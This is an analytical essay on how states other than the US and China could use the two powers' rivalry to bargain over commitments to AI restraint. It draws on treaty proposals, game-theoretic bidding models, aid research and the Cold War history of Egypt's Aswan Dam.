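# Third states playing the United States and China against each other over AI

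## What AI restraint would ask of other states

Developers in the United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and several groups of researchers want governments to halt or cap that work by treaty. Such a treaty would have to bind other countries too, since developers there could otherwise carry on. A government in Southeast Asia or the Gulf might therefore one day be asked not to build frontier AI or host the data centres that train it. American and Chinese officials would probably be courting that government at the same time, each side offering models, chips and money in the hope of keeping the other out. Their rivalry might let the government negotiate better terms for agreeing, or let it refuse.

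An AI holder is a state whose developers build frontier AI. Today there are two, the United States and China. Every other state, from France to Malawi, is a third state. Restraint is a state's commitment not to build, host or acquire frontier AI above an agreed limit. An inducement is anything others offer in return for restraint, such as access to models, chips, money or a security guarantee. No restraint agreement exists, though there are proposals for one and some limited talks between the two holders.

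### Why there are only two holders

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and training on that scale requires thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at about $500,000. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, which would cost over $3 billion at that price, excluding buildings and electricity.

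Money alone would not be enough, because a few companies control the supply of AI chips, although China has begun to build its own supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs for them. A third state hoping to become a holder would have to buy from these firms, and so would depend on the governments that license their exports.

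Third states still matter to any halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but even if the second is several years too short, a pact between the two countries would delay frontier AI elsewhere without preventing it.

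### Where the limit would sit

Most proposals set their threshold by the amount of computation used in training, because counting chips is easier than predicting capabilities. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds that differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ FLOP, favoured by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI.

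The consequences of crossing the threshold also vary. In some schemes, a developer above it must submit to audits. In others, only a joint international laboratory may exceed it, and a few add a higher threshold that nobody may cross. Scholefield and colleagues favour a conditional treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee large training runs and could pause them if the risk were unacceptable. A third state could reasonably ask for more in return for signing a ban than for signing this treaty, because it would be giving up the activity rather than accepting supervision of it.

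The limit would also change over time. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of about three each year according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use, so a fixed threshold would gradually allow more capable models. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review the threshold at least once a year. A government that accepted restraint would therefore be agreeing to a limit that others could later tighten, and it would need to account for that when deciding what to ask for in return at the start.

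### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed account of what third states would have to do is the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which includes a full treaty text with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

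An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as its first members. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. The Council could admit new members and invite other states to take part in its debates. The draft leaves the Council's eventual membership to negotiation, so a powerful third state might hold out for a seat. Only Council members would pay into the regular budget.

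The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Either country's inspectors could withhold approval, so a third state could not win American consent by threatening to turn to China.

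The ban would apply well below the frontier. The drafters calculate that sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the prohibited level. At the same rate per chip, 1,600 H100s would reach that level in about a week, and they would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. Many governments and universities could afford that. Restraint would require them to give up something they could do now, even if they had no prospect of matching the leading American or Chinese developers.

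The draft would require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility. Each state would have 120 days to file a register of such clusters, with locations and quantities, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors would continuously monitor how the chips were used, and their permitted methods include a remote switch that would let the Council turn chips off. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training and on better chips. To check compliance, the United States and China could interview researchers in third states and place auditors in some organisations there.

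The draft treats states inside and outside the agreement very differently:

| | A state that joins | A state that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | May own and buy them; approval is the default | May not expect to buy them; denial is the default |
| Chip-making equipment | Needs the consent of the whole Council for each purchase | Denial is the default |
| Other advanced chips | Faces no new restriction on purchases | Needs the technical body's authorisation |
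| Use of current AI | Continues, under inspection | Continues through rented computing or online access, unless members close that route |
| Pressure | Inspections, and action against violations | Export controls, then sanctions; members may disrupt a superintelligence project |

Scher and colleagues describe the right to own and make chips without a hostile response as a positive incentive to join the agreement. It is an odd incentive, since most third states can already buy AI chips and would lose that access only because the agreement took it away from outsiders. The drafters also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible rewards, but the articles on chip sales and chip use don't provide for any amount of computing power or any payment. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the combined influence of the United States and China, which they expect to bring in nearly all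 other states, including reluctant ones. They also concede that countries with large economies or armed forces will join only if the terms suit their interests.

A state that stayed out of a treaty would keep the chips it already owned and could still use existing open-weight models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no treaty could recall them. But the state would lose access to new chips, and most AI chips last only a few years.

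### Shared benefits as an inducement

Other proposals start with what third states would receive. Claire Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), distinguish between sharing the resources for AI development, such as computing power, access to finished systems, and the money that AI brings in. They list geopolitical aims, economic development and technological self-determination among the motives for sharing. A joint laboratory could also be an inducement if its members had a claim on what it produced. Scholefield and colleagues found several plans for one, including Miotti and Wasil's "Multinational AGI Consortium", which would develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP on behalf of its members. The obvious precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

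These benefits differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A company can cut off online access to a model in an afternoon. Chips stay in the country that received them, but they wear out or become outdated. Chip factories could supply a country for many years. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up an industry and then withdraw, so their draft makes chipmaking equipment much harder to obtain than chips. A third state would prefer the lasting assets because they would protect it if a holder later broke its promise, but they would also make it easier for the third state to break its own.

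### What different states could give up

Only a few third states could attempt frontier AI themselves. France has its own developer, Mistral, and Britain, Japan and South Korea have the money and researchers to try. A halt would require these states to give up a real option to build it, and one that left them out might not last.

Hosts of data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, provide land, electricity and permits, often for chips that foreign companies own. For them, restraint would mean registering those chips, admitting inspectors and turning some customers away. The United States already limits what hosts can sell to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in November 2026, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese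 companies rent computing power. Washington imposed these limits through its own export controls, and a host that depends on American chips has little choice but to comply.

Suppliers can also offer help in restraining everyone else. The Netherlands could stop a newcomer from making advanced chips by barring ASML from selling to it, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory that AI chips require. Taiwan's position is the most awkward, because China claims it and most states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by an agreement without signing it, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mineral exporters have comparable influence only where buyers cannot easily find another source.

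Most countries mainly buy AI. A country that promised never to train a frontier model would give up almost nothing today, and a holder has little reason to offer much in return. The promise could become more valuable later. If the computation needed for a given capability really does fall threefold each year, it will fall more than two-hundredfold in five years, and a modest national budget could then cover training a model that only a holder can train now. These countries would do better to bargain with the promise later, provided that chips were still for sale.

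### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risk, but not about limits on development. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue for November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. President Donald Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

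Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

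Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. Neither government has explained how this would work, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

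None of these announcements caps training in either country or includes any request to a third state. At the September summit, both governments said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, Fortune reported. So the two rivals can press a third state in the same direction when they both dislike what it might build. It is harder to judge whether they would do so over AI, because neither has accepted a limit on its own developers.

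Today the United States and China mostly offer third states a place in one camp or the other, for example through Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, or the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. Nobody can yet observe what a third state would demand in return for restraint, so the evidence has to come by analogy from these AI offers, the aid that both superpowers gave during the Cold War, later competition between donors, and the bargains that persuaded some states to give up nuclear weapons.

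## How a rival's offer raises the price

A government plays two rivals off against each other when it uses one rival's offer to get better terms from the other. Suppose a Gulf state wants American AI chips, and Washington will sell them only if American inspectors may visit the state's data centres. The state invites the Chinese company Huawei to bid for the same project, and Washington drops the inspection demand so that Huawei doesn't get the project. This counts as playing the rivals off against each other only if Washington would have kept the demand without Huawei's bid.

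A hedging state also keeps ties with both rivals, but it does so to limit the damage if either fails or turns hostile. A ministry that rents American cloud services and trains its engineers on Chinese open-weight models is hedging, even if it pays full price for everything. Non-alignment is a declared policy of joining neither bloc. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) quotes a 1963 speech in which Kenya's prime minister, Jomo Kenyatta, summed up a common version of it: "We want to befriend all, and we want aid from everyone." Balancing means arming or allying against a state one fears, and a government that has allied with one rival for protection will find it hard to threaten to leave.

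Meyer and Wesseler show that many non-aligned countries took money from both superpowers during the Cold War. That doesn't prove that they played the superpowers against each other, since a state that was only hedging would also have taken money from both. The test is whether the state got more than it would have if only one superpower had been interested.

### Two bidders for one state

A party's outside option is what it can get if the negotiation fails. This sets the lowest price it will accept, because no government gains by signing for less than it could get elsewhere. Denial value is what one rival will pay to keep something from the other, apart from any use it has for the thing itself. The United States might pay to keep the Chinese navy out of a port even if it had no use for the port.

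The numbers in this example are invented. Power A gains 10 from a state's allegiance and loses 6 if Power B gets it. B gains 8 from the state's allegiance and loses 4 if A gets it. The state loses 2 by siding with either power, perhaps through lost trade or anger at home.

If only A is interested, the state's outside option is to stay neutral, so it will accept anything above 2. A will pay anything below 10. The price will be between 2 and 10, depending on who bargains better.

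Now B also bids. Before paying for it, A gains 10 if it wins the state and loses 6 if B wins it, so A will bid up to 16. B gains 8 if it wins and loses 4 if A does, so it stops at 12, and A wins for slightly more. The state's lowest acceptable price has risen from 2 to 12, although siding with A costs it no more than before.

| Outcome | Price | A's result | B's result | State's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
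| Nobody buys | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A bids, and the state bargains badly | 2 | +8 | −4 | 0 |
| Only A bids, and the state bargains well | 10 | 0 | −4 | +8 |
| Both bid, and A wins | 12 | −2 | −4 | +10 |

A has paid 12 for something worth 10 to it, so it is 2 worse off than if nobody had bought. It was still right to keep bidding, because dropping out would have left it 6 worse off. Part of the price comes from fear of the other side. If neither power minded the other winning, B would have stopped at 8 and A would have bought the state for about that price, gaining about 2.

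Both powers would have done better if neither had bid, so they have a reason to collude by agreeing not to outbid each other. But such an agreement is fragile, because if B keeps to it, A can break it and buy the state for little more than 2. The powers may find it easier to divide states between them. With two states like this one, A could buy the first and B the second, each for about 2. A would then gain 8 on its own purchase and lose 6 on B's, while B would gain 6 and lose 4. Each power would come out 2 ahead, and the two states would get almost nothing.

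The value of B's bid to the state also depends on how well the state would have bargained without it. If A would have paid 9 with no rival, B's bid raises the price by only 3, to 12. That 12 is a minimum, since A would pay up to 16 if the state knew how to hold out for it.

### When the threat is not believable

A may doubt that the state would go over to B, perhaps because the state's army depends on A's weapons. Suppose B's offer of 12 stands, and A can make one final offer. If A offers just above 2, a bluffing state accepts and A gains about 8, but a state that meant its threat goes to B and A loses 6. If A matches B's offer, it loses 2 for certain. The low offer is better for A on average unless A thinks the threat is at least 71 per cent likely to be real. The state therefore has to be quite convincing to get A to match B's offer, even though A has a lot to lose.

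A state's known sympathies can also lower its price. Suppose the state would lose 5 instead of 2 by siding with B, because its people dislike B. B's offer of 12 is then worth only 7 to the state, and A can win with an offer of 9. A power's known friends therefore get less from it than undecided states do, which gives them a reason to hide their sympathies.

*Playing Hard to Get* (Luongo 2024) models this kind of bluff. A donor wants a recipient to adopt a policy but doesn't know whether the recipient already favours it. The recipient first signals its view, for example through a vote at the United Nations or a visit from the donor's opponent. The donor then offers aid on condition that the recipient adopts the policy. A false signal does the recipient's leader some harm at home. In equilibrium, if that harm is small and the donor cares enough about the policy, some recipients that favour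 the policy pretend not to, and the donor pays at least some of them.

The donor may pay even when it suspects a bluff. In Luongo's payoffs, the policy is worth 10 to the donor, and a recipient that truly dislikes it would need 4 to adopt it. Paying gives the donor 6 for certain, while refusing gives it 10 if the recipient was bluffing and nothing otherwise. The donor should therefore pay unless it thinks the chance of a bluff is above 60 per cent.

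Luongo offers Uganda as an example. Uganda held a seat on the UN Security Council when the major powers wanted new sanctions on Iran, and it hosted Iran's president three weeks before the vote. It then voted for the sanctions and received concessions on security issues it cared about. South Africa abstained on a resolution condemning Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and later took part in military exercises with Russia, after which American officials arranged several prominent visits. This is a weaker example, because visits are not aid and South Africa may have had other reasons for its position, such as oil and arms.

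Bluffing can also backfire at home. When the Greek prime minister George Papandreou proposed a referendum on an unpopular bailout, the backlash within his own government forced him out. A leader who courts Beijing to gain leverage with Washington runs a similar risk if the army or business elite has close ties to the United States.

### Uneven rivals and threats of punishment

The less eager bidder sets the price. If B gained only 2 from the state's allegiance and lost only 1 when A got it, B would bid no more than 3, and A could win by offering slightly more, however much A wanted the state.

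Meyer and Wesseler reach a similar result in a model where the state can choose any position between the two powers. Each power offers payments and threatens to cut trade if the state moves too far away from it. Payments are highest where the powers are evenly matched, much as political parties spend most in swing constituencies. Where one power dominates, the weaker one has little reason to spend much, and the stronger one has less need to. For example, neither superpower gave much aid to Latin America during the Cold War, when the United States dominated the region's trade.

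Their model also covers what happens when one rival withdraws its aid. The United States has shut down USAID, its foreign aid agency, and Meyer and Wesseler calculate that China would respond by cutting its own aid to most countries, because it could buy their alignment for less. But they expect Chinese aid to rise in some countries in Latin America and Eastern Europe, where China now has a better chance of drawing governments away from the United States.

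Threats lower the price too. In the illustration, suppose A can do 5 worth of damage to the state's economy if the state sides with B. B's offer of 12 then leaves the state with 5 after its costs, and A can match that by paying 7. If B can do equal damage to a state that sides with A, the threats cancel and the price returns to 12. A rival can therefore help a third state without offering money, by reducing the effect of the other power's threats. A country whose data centres run on American chips has little such protection unless China can replace the chips.

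### Selling to both, and being paid in advance

A state can often sell to both powers. Suppose it can sell A a naval base and B a mining concession, neither power objects to the other's purchase, and each sale costs the state 2. It then bargains with each power separately and gets between 2 and 10 from A and between 2 and 8 from B. The total could be well above or well below 12, but neither power has any reason to outbid the other. If A insists on exclusivity, the state must give up B's offer, so the two powers are again bidding against each other and A should expect to pay more.

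Meyer and Wesseler help to explain why both superpowers paid the same countries. Standard models predict that when donors make conditional offers for a single decision, only the winner pays. Meyer and Wesseler point out that a government makes many decisions, such as how to vote at the United Nations and whom to support in a conflict. It can sell some to each side, so over time both sides pay.

The price also depends on whether the powers pay before the state delivers. Suppose both must pay in advance, and each thinks there is an even chance that the state will take the money and side with the other. A will then pay at most 8 and B at most 6, half their earlier limits, and the price falls from about 12 to about 6. If the state has to deliver first, it bears the risk that the power never pays. Paying in instalments reduces both risks, if the state can also take back what it has given.

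Rivalry makes promises harder to enforce. A superpower that cut off aid to punish a broken promise could drive the recipient to the other side. Meyer and Wesseler cite earlier work finding that, for this reason, Cold War donors could not credibly attach conditions to aid. This helped recipients once they had the money. But a donor that expects broken promises has less reason to pay much for them, so a state with a good offer from the rival may also need to show that it can keep its word.

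### Models of aid exchanged for policy

Most of the formal work on this kind of exchange concerns foreign aid. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2007) assumes that leaders want to stay in office as long as possible. Each leader depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support keeps the leader in power. This coalition comes from a larger selectorate, the people with some say in choosing the leader. One leader can use aid to buy a policy from another.

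*A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) models aid as payment for policy concessions. In the model, the most likely sellers are poor states whose leaders need only a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, the people with a say in choosing the leader. A dictator who depends on a few hundred officers can use the aid to compensate them for an unpopular concession. An elected leader has to satisfy millions of people and relies more on public goods such as roads and schools, which makes supporters harder to compensate. When such a leader does sell, the price is higher. The paper found both patterns in aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001.

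If the same holds for AI, the states best placed to build frontier models would be the hardest to pay off. France, Japan and South Korea are rich democracies whose leaders would have to defend a promise of restraint to voters. Autocracies that host data centres might accept smaller payments.

These models assume that the donor knows what the recipient wants, as Luongo observes, so they leave no room for bluffing. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2016 paper on competition and collaboration in aid-for-policy deals makes the same assumption and also assumes that both sides keep their promises. As in some other models, only one power ends up paying, so the paper fits a single contested decision better than a long relationship in which both powers keep paying.

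Donors may also avoid each other instead of bidding. *Contesting Influence* (Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro, 2026) summarises a 1976 model by Dudley and Montmarquette in which a donor gets less political benefit from a recipient when other donors are active there, so donors tend to specialise in different countries. Caiazzo and colleagues argue that the desire to limit a rival's influence has the opposite effect, drawing donors into the same countries, and they and others have tested this prediction statistically. Denial value can account for the difference, because a donor that wants to keep its rival out has to compete where the rival is, while one that only wants favours can look for them somewhere cheaper.

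Williams, in *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid*, expresses this in one equation. Donor *i* achieves *Xᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *ηxⱼ* in country *x*, where *xᵢ* is its own aid, *xⱼ* is the other donor's aid, and *η* (eta) lies between −1 and 1. If *η* is −0.5, every $10 of the rival's aid cancels out $5 of the donor's own, which gives the donor a reason to spend more there. If *η* is positive, the rival's aid also serves the donor's aims, so the donor can spend its own elsewhere. A Chinese malaria programme might lead Washington to spend less on malaria in that country, while a Chinese naval base could lead it to spend more there. A third state therefore can't expect every Chinese offer to produce a better American one.

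### When donors manage to collude

Steinwand (2015), in *Compete or Coordinate?*, found that donors competed when a recipient had no lead donor, meaning one with an exclusive and long-lasting tie to it. When a recipient did have one, he found evidence that donors colluded over aid that brings them private benefits, such as political favours. Lead donorship has long been declining, which should give more recipients a chance to play donors off against each other. But a third state that commits itself to one AI holder could acquire a lead donor and lose the other holder's bids.

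*Donor Competition for Aid Impact, and Aid Fragmentation* (Annen and Moers, 2012) models aid donors that each want more impact than the others. In the model, these donors spread their budgets over many countries and can't carry out agreements to coordinate. Washington and Beijing care about who is ahead in AI, so this result gives third states some reason to expect them to keep bidding against each other.

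Shared interests don't necessarily make collusion easier. In *Can Washington and China Cooperate in Foreign Aid?*, Williams compares cooperative and uncooperative outcomes in the two-donor model. When the donors' aims conflict everywhere, both can gain by cooperating, as A and B can in the illustration. When they share some aims and conflict on others, cooperating leaves at least one donor worse off half the time. The United States and China have such a mix of aims, so they might agree to stop bidding only if the one that lost by the agreement received something in return.

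### Allies that get good terms without a rival bid

Weak states sometimes do well against a strong partner without threatening to leave it. Robert Keohane's 1971 essay *The Big Influence of Small Allies* described the United States as an elephant yoked to smaller animals that had often managed to lead it. The United States then had defence pacts or close political ties with almost forty smaller countries, and Keohane thought these alliances had increased the small countries' leverage over it. James's *Influencing the United States* updates the list of tactics that allies use, which includes bargaining, lobbying (sometimes through diasporas), and building political and institutional bonds.

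*Arms for influence?*, a study of American arms sales, describes one such tactic, "loyalty coercion", in which junior partners use rhetorical and symbolic moves to extract more resources from a far stronger senior partner. A US administration that has called an ally indispensable will find it awkward to refuse that ally's next request. If Japan or South Korea obtained generous terms for AI restraint, Chinese competition might be only a small part of the reason.

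### Who receives the better terms

A higher price for the state need not help its citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that aid-for-policy deals benefit the leaders on both sides and leave the donor's citizens no worse off, but harm the recipient's citizens. The concession hurts those citizens, while their leader can spend the aid on the supporters who keep the government in office. In the bidding example, the state's gain of 10 could therefore be a gain of 12 for the leader's circle and a loss of 2 for most of its people. A bigger payment could harm citizens further by making the leader harder to remove.

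*Aid is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2016) disputes the broader claim that aid props up autocrats as oil revenue does, arguing that donors want different things from their aid. This is a fair objection to treating all aid alike, but it is less reassuring when two powers are competing for a government's allegiance. A donor that fears losing the government to its rival has little reason to insist that the money reach the public.

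The form of payment can change who benefits. Electricity or cheap computing for universities reaches more people than cash for the security services, though a leader may prefer the cash. Many donors can also strain a small administration, which has to deal with each one's projects and rules, but GlobalDev calls the evidence that this harms recipients partial and weak. Rival powers can do much more damage when they compete for the support of factions instead of governments. The superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola's civil war, and most Angolans gained nothing from the contest.

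A leader may be especially tempted to sell restraint because the payment arrives now, while much of the burden falls on later governments that might have wanted to build frontier AI. A leader who expects to be out of office by then could accept a price that is too low for the country, even with two rivals bidding.

### What playing off requires

The models and the bidding example suggest seven conditions for a rival's offer to raise the price much. If one clearly fails, the offer should have little effect, and if the state got much better terms anyway, there is probably another explanation.

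1. Both rivals want what the state is selling, and the less eager one would pay more than the state could have got from the other alone.
2. A sale to one rival at least partly shuts out the other. The price rises further if the loser also fears what the winner will do with the purchase.
3. The state could really accept either offer, and could survive whatever punishment the losing rival might impose.
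4. The rival that ends up paying believes that the state might choose the other.
5. The rivals have no agreement or tacit practice of holding down their bids, dividing states between them or pressing the state together.
6. No other state can supply the same thing for much less.
7. The state and the buyer can each hold something back until the other performs, or trust each other enough to do without this.

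## What non-aligned states got from both superpowers

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence in newly independent countries, and governments in Cairo, New Delhi, Kabul and Jakarta took money and arms from both. Many diplomatic records are now public, so historians can compare what each superpower offered with what it believed its rival was offering. Some governments clearly gained from the rivalry, but a government could also lose a good offer by pressing too hard, or find that only one side had what it needed.

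### Non-alignment as a policy

India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, popularised the term "non-alignment" for staying out of both superpowers' military alliances. In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung, in Indonesia, to condemn colonialism and discuss cooperation. Several already had superpower allies, including Pakistan and Turkey, which were allied with the United States, and China, which was allied with the Soviet Union. The first conference limited to non-aligned states met in Belgrade in September 1961, with Nehru, Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser, Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah and Yugoslavia's Josip Broz Tito among its sponsors. Nehru suggested inviting Ireland and Sweden, but the other sponsors refused because they did not want non-alignment confused with legal neutrality in wartime.

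*Neutralism And Nonalignment*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, describes several motives for nonalignment. Nehru feared that a war between the superpowers would engulf the world, and thought India could help prevent one by carrying messages between them. Leaders of new states also used an independent foreign policy to express nationalism and hold divided countries together. Nasser wanted to unite the Arab states under Egyptian leadership. Aid on good terms was an important by-product, but not usually the main aim.

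Nehru kept to non-alignment even after China attacked India in 1962, when an alliance might have brought more Western arms. A government this committed to non-alignment could not easily threaten to join the other bloc. It could offer smaller concessions, such as keeping one side's engineers out of a project or softening its criticism of a war. It could also affect how much aid other states received. According to the encyclopedia article, the United States gave its allies more aid when their non-aligned neighbours were doing well, to compensate them for the restrictions that came with an alliance.

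### Egypt gets an offer for the Aswan High Dam

Nasser wanted to build a dam across the Nile at Aswan that would control floods, generate electricity and increase Egypt's farmland by a third. American officials put its cost at $1.1 billion. Egypt could pay for labour and concrete itself, but it needed $400 million to $500 million in foreign currency for equipment and engineers.

Weapons came first. On 21 May 1955, the Soviet ambassador, Daniel Solod, offered Nasser economic help, including with the dam, and Nasser asked about arms. In the June 1956 *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, the American ambassador, Henry Byroade, wrote that Nasser had spent the summer of 1955 trying to buy American weapons on terms that would let him refuse the Soviet ones. Washington would not help finance the purchase unless he moved towards a settlement with Israel. Secretary of State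 John Foster Dulles thought the Soviet offer was a bluff. In September, Egypt agreed to take about $200 million worth of Soviet arms in exchange for cotton, with Czechoslovakia as the official supplier.

Solod delivered an offer for the dam on 12 October. Time's *Egypt* reported that Moscow would lend $300 million for 30 years at 2 per cent interest and finish the work in six years, instead of the 15 Western engineers expected. Five days later, the Egyptian ambassador in Washington, Ahmed Hussein, told Dulles that Egypt would prefer American money. On 20 October, the United States announced that it intended to help, according to *Suez Crisis, 1956* (Hill, 1974), a study based on classified American records.

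The British were just as anxious. Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, warned in a message reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* that a Soviet dam could give Moscow dominant influence in the region. Although his own government thought Egypt might well default, he asked whether a consortium of British, French and West German firms could sign a contract before the World Bank had finished its usual checks.

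Egypt might have received a Western loan without any Soviet bid. The consortium had been negotiating for about a year, and on 30 August the World Bank had told Egypt that the project was sound. But the Bank had taken two years to get that far, and the American announcement came eight days after Solod's visit. The grants are even harder to explain without the Soviet offer. Hoover's *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State*, which set out the American position on 2 December, predicted that Egypt would probably turn to Moscow if the West refused. Western money was therefore needed to keep the Soviets out, which made denial value an explicit part of the American position.

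In mid-December Britain and the United States formally offered about $70 million at once, $56 million of it American, and said they would consider later support, expected to total $130 million. The World Bank would lend $200 million for 40 years at 5 per cent. Hill puts the immediate grants at $84 million, but probably counts the British share twice, since only $70 million fits the expected total of $400 million.

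On money alone, this was a better offer than the one Time described. The Soviet loan, repaid in equal annual instalments, would have cost Egypt about $13.4 million a year for 30 years. The World Bank loan would have cost about $11.7 million a year for 40 years, and Egypt might have received $200 million more in other aid, much of it as grants.

The Western money came with more conditions. Egypt had to agree with Sudan on how to share the Nile, put the work out to competitive tender, let the Bank influence its spending priorities and avoid foreign debts that might prevent repayment. The debt restriction was close to a demand for exclusivity, because Egypt was already committing its cotton to pay for Soviet arms. The Soviet bid had produced money quickly, but the West still insisted on these terms.

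### The offer is withdrawn

Nasser tried to improve the terms. In February 1956, he accepted a World Bank role in economic policy but objected to the clauses on Sudan and on supervision of Egypt's spending, which he called "a denigration of Egypt". Parker Hart, then deputy head of the American embassy, recalled this in an interview collected by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. The Bank's president, Eugene Black, left Cairo thinking a deal was still likely. Hart sent the details to Washington and heard nothing for some time.

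The offer was losing support there. Secret American efforts to arrange peace between Egypt and Israel had stalled. In May, Nasser recognised the communist government in Beijing, partly because he feared a United Nations arms embargo would cut off his Soviet weapons, and Beijing, which was outside the UN, would not be bound by it. Cotton growers in the American South did not want Egypt to grow more cotton, and Israel's supporters in Congress did not want to strengthen Nasser.

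American officials started to stall. By April, they had decided neither to break off the talks nor to encourage Egypt, according to a memorandum that Hill quotes. They also worried that Egypt might now sign with Moscow, so they considered preventing an Egyptian-Sudanese agreement on the Nile, even though such an agreement was a condition of their own offer.

George Allen, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the region, expected the friendly governments of Iraq, Turkey and Iran to react badly if the West paid for Nasser's dam. A British paper attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (11 July 1956) also included a complaint about doing more for a hostile government than for friends. Power A in the bidding example has to consider only one state's price, but a real donor also has to consider what its allies will demand when they see a neutral paid for talking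 to the other side.

By July, nobody in Washington was sure whether Nasser had a firm Soviet offer. Some reports said that when the Soviet foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, visited Cairo in June, he offered $400 million, repayable in cotton over 60 years without interest. A British report said he had talked only in general terms. Allen, in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, speculated that Nasser had no Soviet offer and needed a Western commitment before he visited Moscow. Dulles told President Dwight Eisenhower on 13 July that waiting had worked, since Egypt was now willing to accept the original terms, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

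Hussein returned to Washington to accept those terms. He told a CIA officer that Shepilov's offer was "frighteningly good" and that Nasser would take it if the West did not commit itself. On 19 July, Dulles told Hussein that the United States was withdrawing. Britain had advised Dulles to "play it long", but Britain and the World Bank also withdrew because both depended on American participation.

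People involved disagreed about why Dulles withdrew the offer. Fraser Wilkins, who ran the State Department's Near Eastern office, blamed Congress. James Cortada, an economic officer in Cairo, believed that Nasser wanted a refusal as an excuse to take over the Suez Canal. *Did Dulles Call Soviet on Aswan?*, a press article kept in the CIA's files, discusses a claim that Dulles was testing whether Moscow would really pay.

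Allen's memorandum suggests that doubts about the Soviet offer were not decisive. He wrote that going ahead with the dam would now contradict the whole of American policy towards Egypt. According to the British paper, the Western offer had lost its value because it was meant largely to limit the Soviet arms deal to a single transaction and keep communist technicians out of Egypt, and Nasser had kept buying arms. By accepting so much from the Soviet side, he had reduced what the West could gain by funding the dam.

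### The canal and the Soviet loans

On 26 July, Nasser nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel invaded Egypt at the end of October, and British and French forces followed. The United States pressed its allies to stop, while the Soviet Union threatened them with missiles. British and French troops left by 22 December, and Egypt kept the canal. Hill considers American opposition the strongest factor in ending the war. Nasser benefited because both superpowers wanted the invaders to leave, although they were not bidding against each other for a contract.

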